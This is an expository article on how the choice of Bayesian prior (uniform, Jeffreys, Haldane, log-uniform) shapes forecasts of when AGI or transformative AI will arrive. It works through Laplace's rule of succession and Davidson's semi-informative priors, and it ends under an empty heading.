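# Choice of priors in Bayesian forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

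## What a prior is and where it enters a forecast of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters have estimated when it will arrive by polling researchers, running prediction markets and extrapolating trends in computing power. A Bayesian forecaster instead starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The forecaster has to choose the prior, and this choice can matter a great deal when the event has never happened.

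### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it first in rough terms, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed definition with alternative conditions, any one of which is enough:

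- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of the transition.

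The term "transformative AI" refers to a larger change than readers often assume. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people took the phrase to mean the much smaller change that people usually call a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced.

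Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than by effects. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines it as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A collection of narrower systems would qualify if together they covered the tasks, but a system that matched people at a hundred times their wage would not. Other writers set the threshold lower or higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, uses the term mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

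Forecasts of transformative AI often rest on models of AGI, for two reasons. First, AGI would probably qualify as transformative AI. Karnofsky expected that anything fitting the usual descriptions of AGI would likely meet his condition about jobs and wages. Second, researchers have been trying to build AGI since a known date, so a forecaster can count the attempts, while attempts at an economic transformation have no comparable start date.

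The substitution can mislead in either direction. AI could transform the economy without being general, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at everything else, and transformative AI would then come before AGI. Or AGI could exist for years before its effects became large. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in widely used products, and it starts to change society measurably. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so that lag is a weak guide to AI. But because some lag is possible, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

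### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

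Suppose someone draws a coin from a box in which half the coins are fair and half land heads 80% of the time. The coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, and a biased coin does so with probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, about 0.00168. The flips are therefore about 1.7 times as probable if the coin is biased, which raises the probability that it is biased from 50% to 63%. If the box had held nine fair coins for every biased one, the same flips would have raised that probability from 10% to only 16%. The two cases differ only in the prior, which is the probability of a biased coin before the flips.

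Usually the possibilities do not come as a list of two. The chance of heads, p, could be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior has to spread probability over the whole interval. The standard tool for this is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

and whose mean is a/(a+b). Its convenience lies in the updating. A run of s heads and f tails has likelihood p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood only adds the exponents, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+s, b+f). The two parameters thus behave like earlier flips that nobody made: a imagined heads and b imagined tails, to which the forecaster adds the real ones.

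With a = b = 1, both exponents are zero, so the density is the same for every value of p. This is the uniform prior. After 7 heads and 3 tails it becomes Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12, or about 0.67. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer on Davidson's method, describes the same calculation as adding "virtual trials", one success and one failure, to the record and then taking the share of successes.

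A prior has a strength as well as a centre. Beta(50, 50) also has a mean of one half, but it is equivalent to a hundred imagined flips, so ten real flips hardly change the mean.

| Prior | Mean before any flips | Mean after 7 heads in 10 | Mean after 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 701/1,002 = 0.70 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.50 | 57/110 = 0.52 | 750/1,100 = 0.68 |

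After ten flips the two priors still lead to quite different conclusions. After a thousand they nearly agree.

The posterior from one batch of evidence serves as the prior for the next. If Beta(8, 4) describes our beliefs after ten flips and the next three flips are tails, the new posterior is Beta(8, 7), the same as if we had updated on all thirteen flips at once. So whether a distribution counts as a prior depends on which evidence has yet to be included. Davidson calls his distribution over the date of AGI a prior because he means readers to update it on evidence he left out, but he notes that it is also a posterior because it already accounts for the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020.

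### Where the prior goes in a forecast of AGI

The most direct way to use the coin model is to put the prior on the chance of success per trial. A trial is one unit of opportunity to develop AGI, such as a calendar year of research. Each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and the forecaster's prior for p is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Davidson, who builds his model this way, calls a the number of virtual successes and b the number of virtual failures. The mean, a/(a+b), is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which he calls the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest version of the method, is the case a = b = 1.

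Another option is to put the prior on the arrival date, or equivalently on the total time the task will take. Fallenstein did this in 2013 with a Pareto distribution, as Davidson recounts. If x years have passed without success, this distribution gives a probability of (x/y)^α that the total exceeds a larger number y, where α sets how quickly the probability falls as y grows. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so after x years of failure, the chance of succeeding in the next x years is the same for every x. Davidson finds this reasonable once a project has run far longer than anyone first expected, but unreasonable near its beginning. A one-year-old field would be as likely to succeed in its second year as a thirty-year-old field in its next thirty, although people know in advance that ambitious research rarely succeeds so soon.

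These two approaches are related, because any prior on p implies a distribution over the trial on which the first success comes. With a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, for example, the probability that the first head comes on flip n is 1/(n(n+1)), which is one half for the first flip, one sixth for the second and one twelfth for the third. When the prior on p is a beta distribution, the implied distribution over trials is called beta-geometric, and a forecaster could start from that without mentioning p. But some distributions over trials don't match any prior on a constant p. If p is constant, the probability of a first success on trial n, judged from the outset, falls as n grows, whatever the prior on p. Someone who in 1956 thought AGI more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the 1960s could not express that belief with a constant yearly chance. Nor can a constant chance produce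 a distribution spread evenly over a span of years. Davidson argues that an even distribution makes sense only for someone who has an end-point, a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of last year determines the probability of every year before it.

A forecaster can also place the prior on the amount of some input that AGI requires, such as years of work by researchers or computing power. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model. In models of this kind, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, the forecaster estimates how much computing power is needed, typically by comparison with the human brain, and then projects when that much will be available. In some versions of Davidson's model, a trial is a 1% increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. A prior of this sort yields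 a date only when combined with a forecast of how fast the input will grow, and an error in that forecast directly affects the date.

Calling a prior uniform means little unless the forecaster names the quantity over which it is uniform. Suppose a forecaster is confident only that AGI requires between 10²⁴ and 10³⁴ computing operations. A prior that is uniform over the number of operations puts about 90% of its probability above 10³³, because most of the numbers in the range lie there. A prior that is uniform over the exponent puts only 10% there, so the two priors lead to very different dates.

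### The 2036 question

We can compare priors on the same numbers by calculating the chance each gives of AGI by the end of 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2026.

The count of trials starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the beginning of AI as a field. At one trial per calendar year, there will have been 70 failed trials by the end of 2026 and ten more trials by the end of 2036. The question assumes that AGI, as Davidson defines it, will not have arrived by the end of 2026. A reader who thinks existing systems already qualify under a looser definition can still accept this assumption, but has to use Davidson's stricter definition for the following ten years as well.

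In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with that estimate, even though his own model concerns AGI. Writing in 2021, he counted 64 failed years, to the end of 2020, and 16 years to come. Counting from 2026, the same prior gives a lower probability of AGI by 2036 because there are more failed years and fewer years left, even if nobody has changed their mind about how hard AGI is. Epoch AI counts 65 failures because its tally runs to 2021.

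In the beta model, 70 failures turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b+70). The chance that the next trial also fails is (b+70)/(a+b+70). If it does fail, the count of failures goes up by one and the calculation repeats, so the chance of AGI within the ten years is

1 − [(b+70)/(a+b+70)] × [(b+71)/(a+b+71)] × … × [(b+79)/(a+b+79)]

Everything in this expression except a and b is fixed by the calendar.

Davidson deliberately limits the evidence in the question. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, stating how much research effort and computing power went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. This person knows nothing about what AI systems can do. A forecaster can add that evidence afterwards as a further update, which is easier to judge once the starting point is clear.

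The prior matters here partly because nobody has observed a success. In the coin example the posterior was Beta(8, 4), and real flips contributed seven of the eight in the first parameter. In the 2036 question the posterior is Beta(a, b+70), so the estimated chance for the next year is a/(a+b+70), and the numerator comes entirely from the forecaster's prior. Failures lower the estimate, but how much they lower it also depends on a and b.

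The second fact is that the first success ends the series, so a forecaster of AGI has only failures to update on. By contrast, someone who doubts a prior about a coin can keep flipping and recording both heads and tails until the prior hardly matters, as was the case after a thousand flips.

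## Does a uniform prior give the frequentist estimate?

A uniform prior favours no value of the yearly chance p over another, but it doesn't lead to the same forecast as the usual frequentist estimate. Frequentists treat probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, so to them p is a fixed unknown number, and they attach no probabilities to its possible values. With a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at their usual estimate of p, but a Bayesian forecast depends on the posterior's mean. After 70 failures, the peak corresponds to no chance of AGI by 2036 and the mean to a chance of about one in eight.

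### The peak and the mean of the posterior

The usual frequentist estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed data most probable. For 7 heads in 10 flips, the likelihood is p⁷ × (1−p)³. The slope of its logarithm is 7/p − 3/(1−p), which equals zero at p = 0.7. In general, s successes in n trials give an estimate of s/n, the observed share of successes.

Under a uniform prior, the posterior density is this likelihood multiplied by a constant, so both peak at the same value of p. The posterior mode, or peak, therefore equals s/n for any record.

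The posterior mean is the average of p over the whole curve. Under a uniform prior it is (s+1)/(n+2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. For the coin it is 8/12, or 0.67, slightly below the peak because the curve stretches further to the left of 0.7 than to the right. With 70 failures and no successes, the likelihood is (1−p)⁷⁰, which is highest at p = 0, so the maximum-likelihood estimate and the posterior mode are both zero. But p cannot be negative, so all the probability lies to the right of the peak, and the mean is 1/72, or 1.4%.

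The forecaster needs the posterior mean because the chance that the next trial succeeds is p averaged over the posterior. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, discuss the reverse of the AGI case, in which the sun has risen every day so far. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 1, which makes tomorrow's sunrise certain. They reject this because no finite record can justify certainty. By the same reasoning, 70 years without AGI cannot show that AGI will never come.

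A frequentist can fairly reply that zero is only an estimate of p, not a forecast, but a forecaster still needs a way to turn that estimate into a probability for the next ten years. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) write in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* that the best a frequentist can do is to insert the estimate into the model as if it were the true value. Doing so gives a probability of 0% for the 2036 question.

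The Beta(0, 0) prior, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane put forward in 1932, does have a posterior mean of exactly s/n, because it contains no imagined flips. Davidson notes that it reproduces the rule of the frequentist Hans Reichenbach, who took the observed share of successes as the probability of the next one. Haldane's prior is improper, meaning that the total area under its density, 1/(p(1−p)), is infinite. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) gives the posterior after s successes in n trials as Beta(s, n−s). For the coin this is Beta(7, 3), a proper distribution with a mean of 0.7. After 70 failures, however, it is Beta(0, 70), and the area under its density is still infinite near p = 0, so there is no posterior and no mean.

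The problem is easier to understand if we treat Haldane's prior as the limit of Beta(ε, ε) as ε approaches zero. In that limit, as *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) points out, half the probability is on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Someone with this prior believes that the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which, so a single failure convinces them that success is impossible. With ε = 0.001, 70 failures reduce the chance of success in the next year to about 1 in 70,000.

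The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is halfway between Haldane's prior and the uniform prior. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys derived it from a general rule that comes up again below.

| Prior | Peak after 7 heads in 10 | Mean after 7 heads in 10 | Peak after 70 failures | Mean after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 | 1/72 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0 | 1/142 |
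| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.70 | no posterior | no posterior |

For the coin, the choice among these priors changes the mean by at most three percentage points. After 70 failures, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior halves the estimated chance for the next year.

### Credible and confidence intervals

Both schools can also report a range for p. The Bayesian range is a credible interval, which contains p with a stated posterior probability. With a uniform prior and 70 failures, the posterior probability that p exceeds x is (1−x)⁷¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 4.13%, so the forecaster assigns 95% probability to the yearly chance being below 4.13%.

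The frequentist range is a confidence interval. Under the exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, its upper limit is the yearly chance of success at which 70 failures in a row would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1−x)⁷⁰ = 0.05 gives 4.19%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit after n failures at 3/n, or 4.3% here. It works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small x, ln(1−x) is close to −x.

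The two exact equations differ only in their exponents, which are 71 and 70. The frequentist upper limit equals the Bayesian limit under a Beta(1, 0) prior, which has one imagined success and no imagined failures. The match is less close for the coin, where the central 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.89 under a uniform prior and from 0.35 to 0.93 by the Clopper–Pearson method.

Even when the two numbers nearly coincide, they mean different things. The 4.13% is a statement about p, given this prior and this record, while the 4.19% is the output of a procedure, and the 95% describes how often that procedure works. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, explain how to check this by calculating the procedure's coverage. For a given true value of p, coverage is the share of intervals that would contain that value if the experiment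 were repeated many times. A 95% method in the strict sense has coverage of at least 95% for every value of p.

For AI, the repetitions would be many separate histories of 70 years of research, all with the same yearly chance of AGI. The frequentist can say that the method fails in at most 5% of such histories, but does not assign a probability to its having failed in ours. Davidson, by contrast, says explicitly that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

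A Bayesian can average over all values of p to get a single probability of AGI by 2036, while the frequentist confidence interval gives only a range. Yearly chances from zero to 4.19% imply a chance of 0% to 35% over ten years, and the method gives no reason to consider any value in between more credible than another.

### Priors that match frequentist intervals

A uniform prior matches the frequentist result exactly in one standard case. Suppose someone takes n measurements of a quantity μ, with normally distributed errors of known variance, and uses a prior that has the same density for every value of μ on the whole number line. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, shows that the posterior for μ is then a normal distribution centred on the average of the measurements. Its spread equals the spread of that average around the true value in repeated experiments.

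With 25 measurements that average 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 2. Under a flat prior on μ, the posterior's peak and mean both equal the maximum-likelihood estimate of 50. The Bayesian and frequentist 95% upper limits are both 50 + 1.645 × 2 = 53.3, and limits calculated this way have exactly 95% coverage for every true μ. Like Haldane's prior, the flat prior is improper, in this case because the number line is infinitely long, but a single measurement makes the posterior proper.

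The agreement depends on μ shifting the whole distribution of the measurements without changing its shape, which makes an error of a given size equally likely whatever μ is. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) cites a 1963 result of Welch and Peers that limits exact matching to models of this kind. Counts of successes don't fit such a model because their spread changes with p. In 70 trials, the observed share of successes varies by about six percentage points either way if p is one half, but by only about one point if p is 1%, and it cannot go below zero.

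For other models, Welch and Peers looked for priors whose credible intervals have approximately the right coverage. Statisticians now call these probability-matching priors. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) attributes the name to Ghosh and Mukerjee. When a model has a single unknown parameter, the Jeffreys prior gives the best match.

Ghosh gives an intuitive argument for this. In a large sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value, but its spread depends on that value. Relabelling the parameter can make the spread the same everywhere, as it is when estimating a normal mean, where a flat prior works. For a chance p, the relabelled parameter is the angle arcsin(2p−1), and a flat prior on this angle is equivalent to a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on p.

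Writers differ in how strongly they state the result. *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure* (2025) describes credible intervals under the Jeffreys prior as coinciding with confidence intervals. Ghosh says more cautiously that the gap in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, and that in many models no prior makes it shrink faster. Cousins and colleagues add that the theorem needs care with counts of successes, because counts are whole numbers. For ten trials and a nominal level of 68.27%, they find that the coverage of Clopper–Pearson intervals is always above that level, while the coverage of Jeffreys intervals is sometimes above and sometimes below it, depending on p.

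A record with no successes is about as far from the theorem's conditions as possible. After 70 failures, the 95% upper limit from the Jeffreys prior is 2.70%, far below the exact frequentist limit of 4.19%. If the true yearly chance were 2.8%, about 14% of histories would contain 70 straight failures, and the Jeffreys limit would be too low in all of them, so its coverage would be 86% instead of 95%. The uniform prior's limit is 4.13%, and its coverage can drop to 94.8% in the same way. So on the upper limit for AGI, the uniform prior agrees with frequentist practice better than the Jeffreys prior, which usually matches best. This result applies only to upper limits after unbroken failure, so it isn't a general reason to use a uniform prior over p.

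### Uniform over which quantity?

The traditional reason for a uniform prior is the principle of indifference, or insufficient reason, which says that possibilities should have equal probability if nothing favours one over another. The principle works well for a die, where everyone divides the possibilities into the same six faces. Robert and colleagues recount that Jeffreys followed Laplace in using it for any finite list of alternatives.

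A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the forecaster has to choose a scale on which the prior is uniform, as with the number of computing operations that AGI might require. Ghosh's example is p², which is the chance of two heads in a row if p is a coin's chance of heads. A uniform prior over p gives a probability of one half that p² is below 0.25, while a uniform prior over p² gives one quarter. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about p², so ignorance gives no reason to prefer either prior. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists this dependence on scale among the standard criticisms of the uniform prior. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) calls the prior non-informative, but specifies that this is "on the scale of" the success probability.

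The problem is severe for AGI because we can look at the same event over different spans of time. A uniform prior on the yearly chance gives a probability of one half to yearly chances above 50%, which amount to more than 99.9% over a decade. So anyone who is evenly undecided about the yearly chance is unintentionally quite confident about the chance per decade.

A forecaster could also apply the principle to the waiting time and leave the yearly chance out of it. Here are three ways to be uniform in the 2036 question:

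- **Uniform on the yearly chance.** The chance that the next ten years all fail is 71/81, which leaves 12.3% for AGI by the end of 2036.
- **Uniform on the waiting time, up to 200 years from 1956.** Seventy of the years have passed and 130 remain, all equally likely. Ten of them fall before the end of 2036, so the answer is 10/130, or 7.7%.
- **Uniform on the logarithm of the waiting time, from 1 to 1,000 years.** Waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years each start with a probability of one third. Given that the wait exceeds 70 years, the chance that it is under 80 is ln(80/70) / ln(1,000/70), or 5.0%.

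The use of the logarithm goes back at least to Jeffreys, who adopted a version of Laplace's rule in which the prior for a quantity that can only be positive is uniform in its logarithm. The advantage of this prior is that it gives the same answer whether one works with the quantity, its square or its reciprocal. Jeffreys was thinking of physics, where some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square. In forecasting, it likewise makes no difference whether one uses the waiting time or the rate, which is one divided by the waiting time.

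The priors on waiting time need end-points, and the upper one strongly affects the results. If the longest possible wait is 100 years instead of 200, the second answer rises to 33%, and if it is 1,000 years, the answer falls to 1.1%. The logarithmic version is less sensitive, and extending its range to 10,000 years lowers its answer from 5.0% to 2.7%. The lower end-point has no effect, since 70 years without AGI have already ruled out every shorter wait.

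Frequentist estimates avoid this difficulty. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p² is the square of the estimate of p, and confidence limits convert in the same way, but the peak of a posterior does not. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes that Haldane's prior is uniform over the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). After 7 heads in 10, the posterior from this prior peaks at 0.75 on the scale of p, but on the scale of log-odds it peaks at the value corresponding to p = 0.7. The posterior from any uniform prior peaks at the maximum-likelihood estimate on the scale on which the prior is uniform and, in general, on no other. So the agreement between the uniform prior and the frequentist estimate, which was already narrow, also depends on choosing to work with p.

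### Jeffreys' invariance rule and its limits

Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same beliefs whichever scale a person starts from. His rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data respond to a small change in the parameter. For one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1−p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. For example, a change in p from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the expected number of heads, while a change from 0.500 to 0.501 is nearly impossible to detect. The square root of this Fisher information is the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2), apart from a constant.

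Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior after conversion back to p, Beta(1/2, 1/2), whether it is applied to p, p², the chance per decade or the log-odds. For the 2036 question, this prior gives 6.4%, about half the answer from the uniform prior.

But Jeffreys' rule isn't the only one whose result doesn't depend on the starting scale. Ghosh presents another, which selects the prior that is optimal under the chi-square divergence, a measure of distance between prior and posterior. For a chance p, this prior is Beta(1/4, 1/4), which gives a 3.3% probability of AGI by 2036. A forecaster who insists on invariance still has to choose between rules whose answers differ by a factor of two.

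| Prior | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the yearly chance | 1.39% | 12.3% |
| Uniform on the waiting time, up to 200 years | 0.77% | 7.7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.70% | 6.4% |
| Uniform on the logarithm of the waiting time, 1 to 1,000 years | 0.53% | 5.0% |
| Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 0.35% | 3.3% |

Jeffreys' rule also depends on the plan for stopping the trials. It uses the Fisher information, which averages over all the results that could have occurred, and those results differ between a plan to flip a fixed number of times and a plan to flip until the first head. The second plan gives the density 1/(p√(1−p)), which is Beta(0, 1/2). Like Haldane's prior, it yields no posterior after 70 failures. This is awkward for AGI forecasts because the first success ends the series, and "keep going until it works" describes the research at least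 as well as "work for 70 years" does. Cousins and colleagues report that the statistician Seymour Geisser rejected the Jeffreys prior for violating the likelihood principle. Under that principle, only the probability of the data that actually occurred should matter, so 70 failures are the same evidence under either plan.

The rule can go badly wrong when there are several unknowns. Robert and colleagues work through Jeffreys' own example, in which many groups of measurements have different means and share one unknown variance. With two measurements per group, the rule leads to a variance estimate that averages about half the true value. Jeffreys saw the problem and made an exception. He was also inconsistent about his prior for p. Early in the chapter of his *Theory of Probability* where he proposes it, he remarks that "we may as well use the uniform distribution", and later in the chapter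 he finds both the uniform prior and Haldane's unsatisfactory.

Two supposedly non-informative priors give different answers from the same data, which Martin and colleagues consider a reason to doubt the whole approach. They propose a method without a prior, which grades each value of p by how compatible it is with the data and then picks the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. In their comparison for unbroken runs of success, the result generally lies between the estimates from the uniform and Jeffreys priors. If the same pattern holds for 70 failures, the estimate for the next year would be between 0.7% and 1.4%. This is a useful check, but the method still requires judgement because they had to choose how to measure error.

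No prior on p is free of information. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* points out that both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors assign a definite probability to every interval. For example, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.1% to yearly chances below one in a thousand, and the Jeffreys prior gives the same range 2%. Judging whether either figure is reasonable for a technology as difficult as AGI requires knowledge of technology, which a rule based only on the form of the model does not use.

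All the beta priors in this comparison also treat success and failure symmetrically, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. This is natural for an unfamiliar coin, because swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" changes nothing that matters, but building AGI in a given year and failing to build it are not interchangeable in that way.

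## Laplace's rule of succession applied to the arrival of AI

Laplace's rule of succession turns an unbroken record into a probability for the next trial. It comes from a uniform prior on p, so it again gives 12.3% for the 2036 question. Forecasters often use the rule for events with little or no precedent because its only input is the length of the record. But the result still depends on the uniform prior, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success.

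### The rule and the sunrise problem

The rule rests on two assumptions. Each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, independently of the others, and every value of p is equally likely beforehand. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n+1)

Before any trials, the chance of 70 straight failures is 1/71 and the chance of 80 is 1/81. Dividing the second by the first gives 71/81, the chance that ten more failures follow the first 70. In general, after n straight failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is (n+1)/(n+m+1), and the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2).

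The formula can be derived without assuming an endless series of trials or a "true" chance p. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989) describes a version that the Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier found in 1799 and the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. An urn holds N balls, black or white, and every possible number of black balls is equally likely. If someone draws n balls without replacement and all are black, the chance that the whole urn is black is (n+1)/(N+1). With 70 draws from an urn of 80 balls, this is again 71/81. So a forecaster who finds it odd to speak of a fixed yearly chance of AGI can still get the same number, provided that the order of successes and failures carries no information.

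The standard illustration is the sunrise problem, which asks how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. David Hume used the example before Laplace, writing in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price disagreed in his appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay of 1764. He imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun return day after day, and argued that no finite number of returns could make the next one certain.

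Laplace put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days by his count, and concluded that the odds in favor of another sunrise were 1,826,214 to one. Critics have mocked this figure ever since, usually without quoting his next sentence, in which he added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Zabell shows that others who used such calculations gave similar warnings. Price wrote that the calculations assume total ignorance of nature, and the logician Augustus De Morgan called the resulting probabilities minimums that other knowledge could raise.

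Laplace's caveat that his rule leaves out other relevant knowledge also applies to AI, but the effect on the forecast is less clear. Astronomy makes another sunrise more likely than we would infer from past sunrises alone. With AI, ambitious research usually takes a long time, which makes an early arrival less likely, but AI systems have improved quickly, which makes it more likely.

### Seventy years without AGI

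When Davidson applied the rule to AGI in 2021, with 64 failed years and 16 to go, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 was 65/81, or 0.80, which left about 20% for AGI. (The product he prints has one factor too many, but it rounds to the same figure.)

The probability of AGI by 2036 is 10/81. The denominator is the same as in the earlier calculation because both end after the 80th trial. Each further year without AGI therefore lowers the probability by 1/81, or 1.2 percentage points.

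After 70 failures, the rule gives a chance of 71/142, or one half, that the next 71 trials all fail, so the median arrival date is the end of 2097. If AGI had still not arrived by then, the new median would be 142 years later. The median wait grows even though AGI becomes no harder to build, because each failure shifts belief towards lower values of p. Yet the chance that all of the next m trials fail, 71/(71+m), approaches zero as m increases. The rule therefore treats AGI as certain to arrive eventually, with no chance that it is unachievable.

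### Early optimism and the unit of time

If the rule is applied from 1956, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving in the first ten. Davidson considers these figures far too high, because people knew in 1956 that highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The Jeffreys prior lowers the ten-year figure only to 82%.

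Seventy years of failure have only partly corrected the early optimism of Laplace's rule, which starts with a 1 in 2 chance of AGI in the first year. The rule now gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year. A forecaster who had started at 1 in 100, with the same one virtual success, would now be at 1 in 170. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the failures so far, whereas a sensible forecaster would have been doubtful before research began.

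The other fault is that the figures for the early years depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Davidson calculates that the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length, so shorter trials imply faster success, and daily trials would imply a 50% chance of AGI on the first day.

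| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99.2% | 12.5% |
| One day | 99.97% | 12.5% |

For a forecast made in 2026, the choice of unit hardly affects the probability that AI arrives by 2036. With k trials a year, that probability is 10k/(80k+1), which is close to 1/8 unless k is very small. The early figures are still a reason to doubt the prior that produced them.

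### A defence of the rule

Davidson (2021) also posted a summary of his work to the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. In the discussion, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he was still tempted to use Laplace's rule.

Sempere's first argument was that a high initial probability matches what the founders of the field believed. In their proposal for the Dartmouth conference, they planned a two-month study by ten people and expected a significant advance on one or more problems such as language use and the formation of concepts. Davidson doubted that the participants would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and over 90% within a decade, and he thought they would have been wrong to do so. He had found that a milestone took more than 50 years on average even in a list of some of the fastest and most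 dramatic technological advances, which leaves out the many failed projects. He accepted that the founders' optimism is some reason for a higher first-trial probability. But the proposal is weak evidence for 50%, because a significant advance on one or more problems is much less than AGI.

Sempere also questioned whether the rule's forecast was too high. He calculated that if AGI is ruled out before 2028, the rule gives about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%. The comparison is uneven because Davidson ruled out AGI only to the end of 2020 for that estimate. When he ruled it out to the end of 2028, his estimate fell to about 4%. The top of his range was then 9%, but only because he expected research inputs to grow faster than in the past, an assumption absent from the simple yearly count.

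A third objection, which is harder to answer, is Sempere's suspicion that Davidson counts the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the initial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", and then lowers it further because decades of research have failed. But we may call AGI highly ambitious only because 65 years of work haven't produced it. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, because AGI would allow nearly all labour to be automated. He conceded, however, that knowing about the failures might have influenced the range he chose, in which case his forecast is too low. Nobody can now choose a 1956 prior without knowing what happened next, so this worry applies to every attempt to improve on Laplace's rule.

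Davidson's strongest argument against Laplace's rule is that it predicted the record badly, giving 64 years of failure a probability of only 1/65. Someone who had divided their belief between this rule and more cautious ones would by now have shifted almost all of it to the cautious ones. Davidson also pointed out that the choice of time unit stops mattering only once the rule implies that AGI would very probably exist already. Together these points make 12.3% hard to defend as a best estimate based on the record of failure alone, though they don't show how much lower the figure should be.

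### A version without a unit of time

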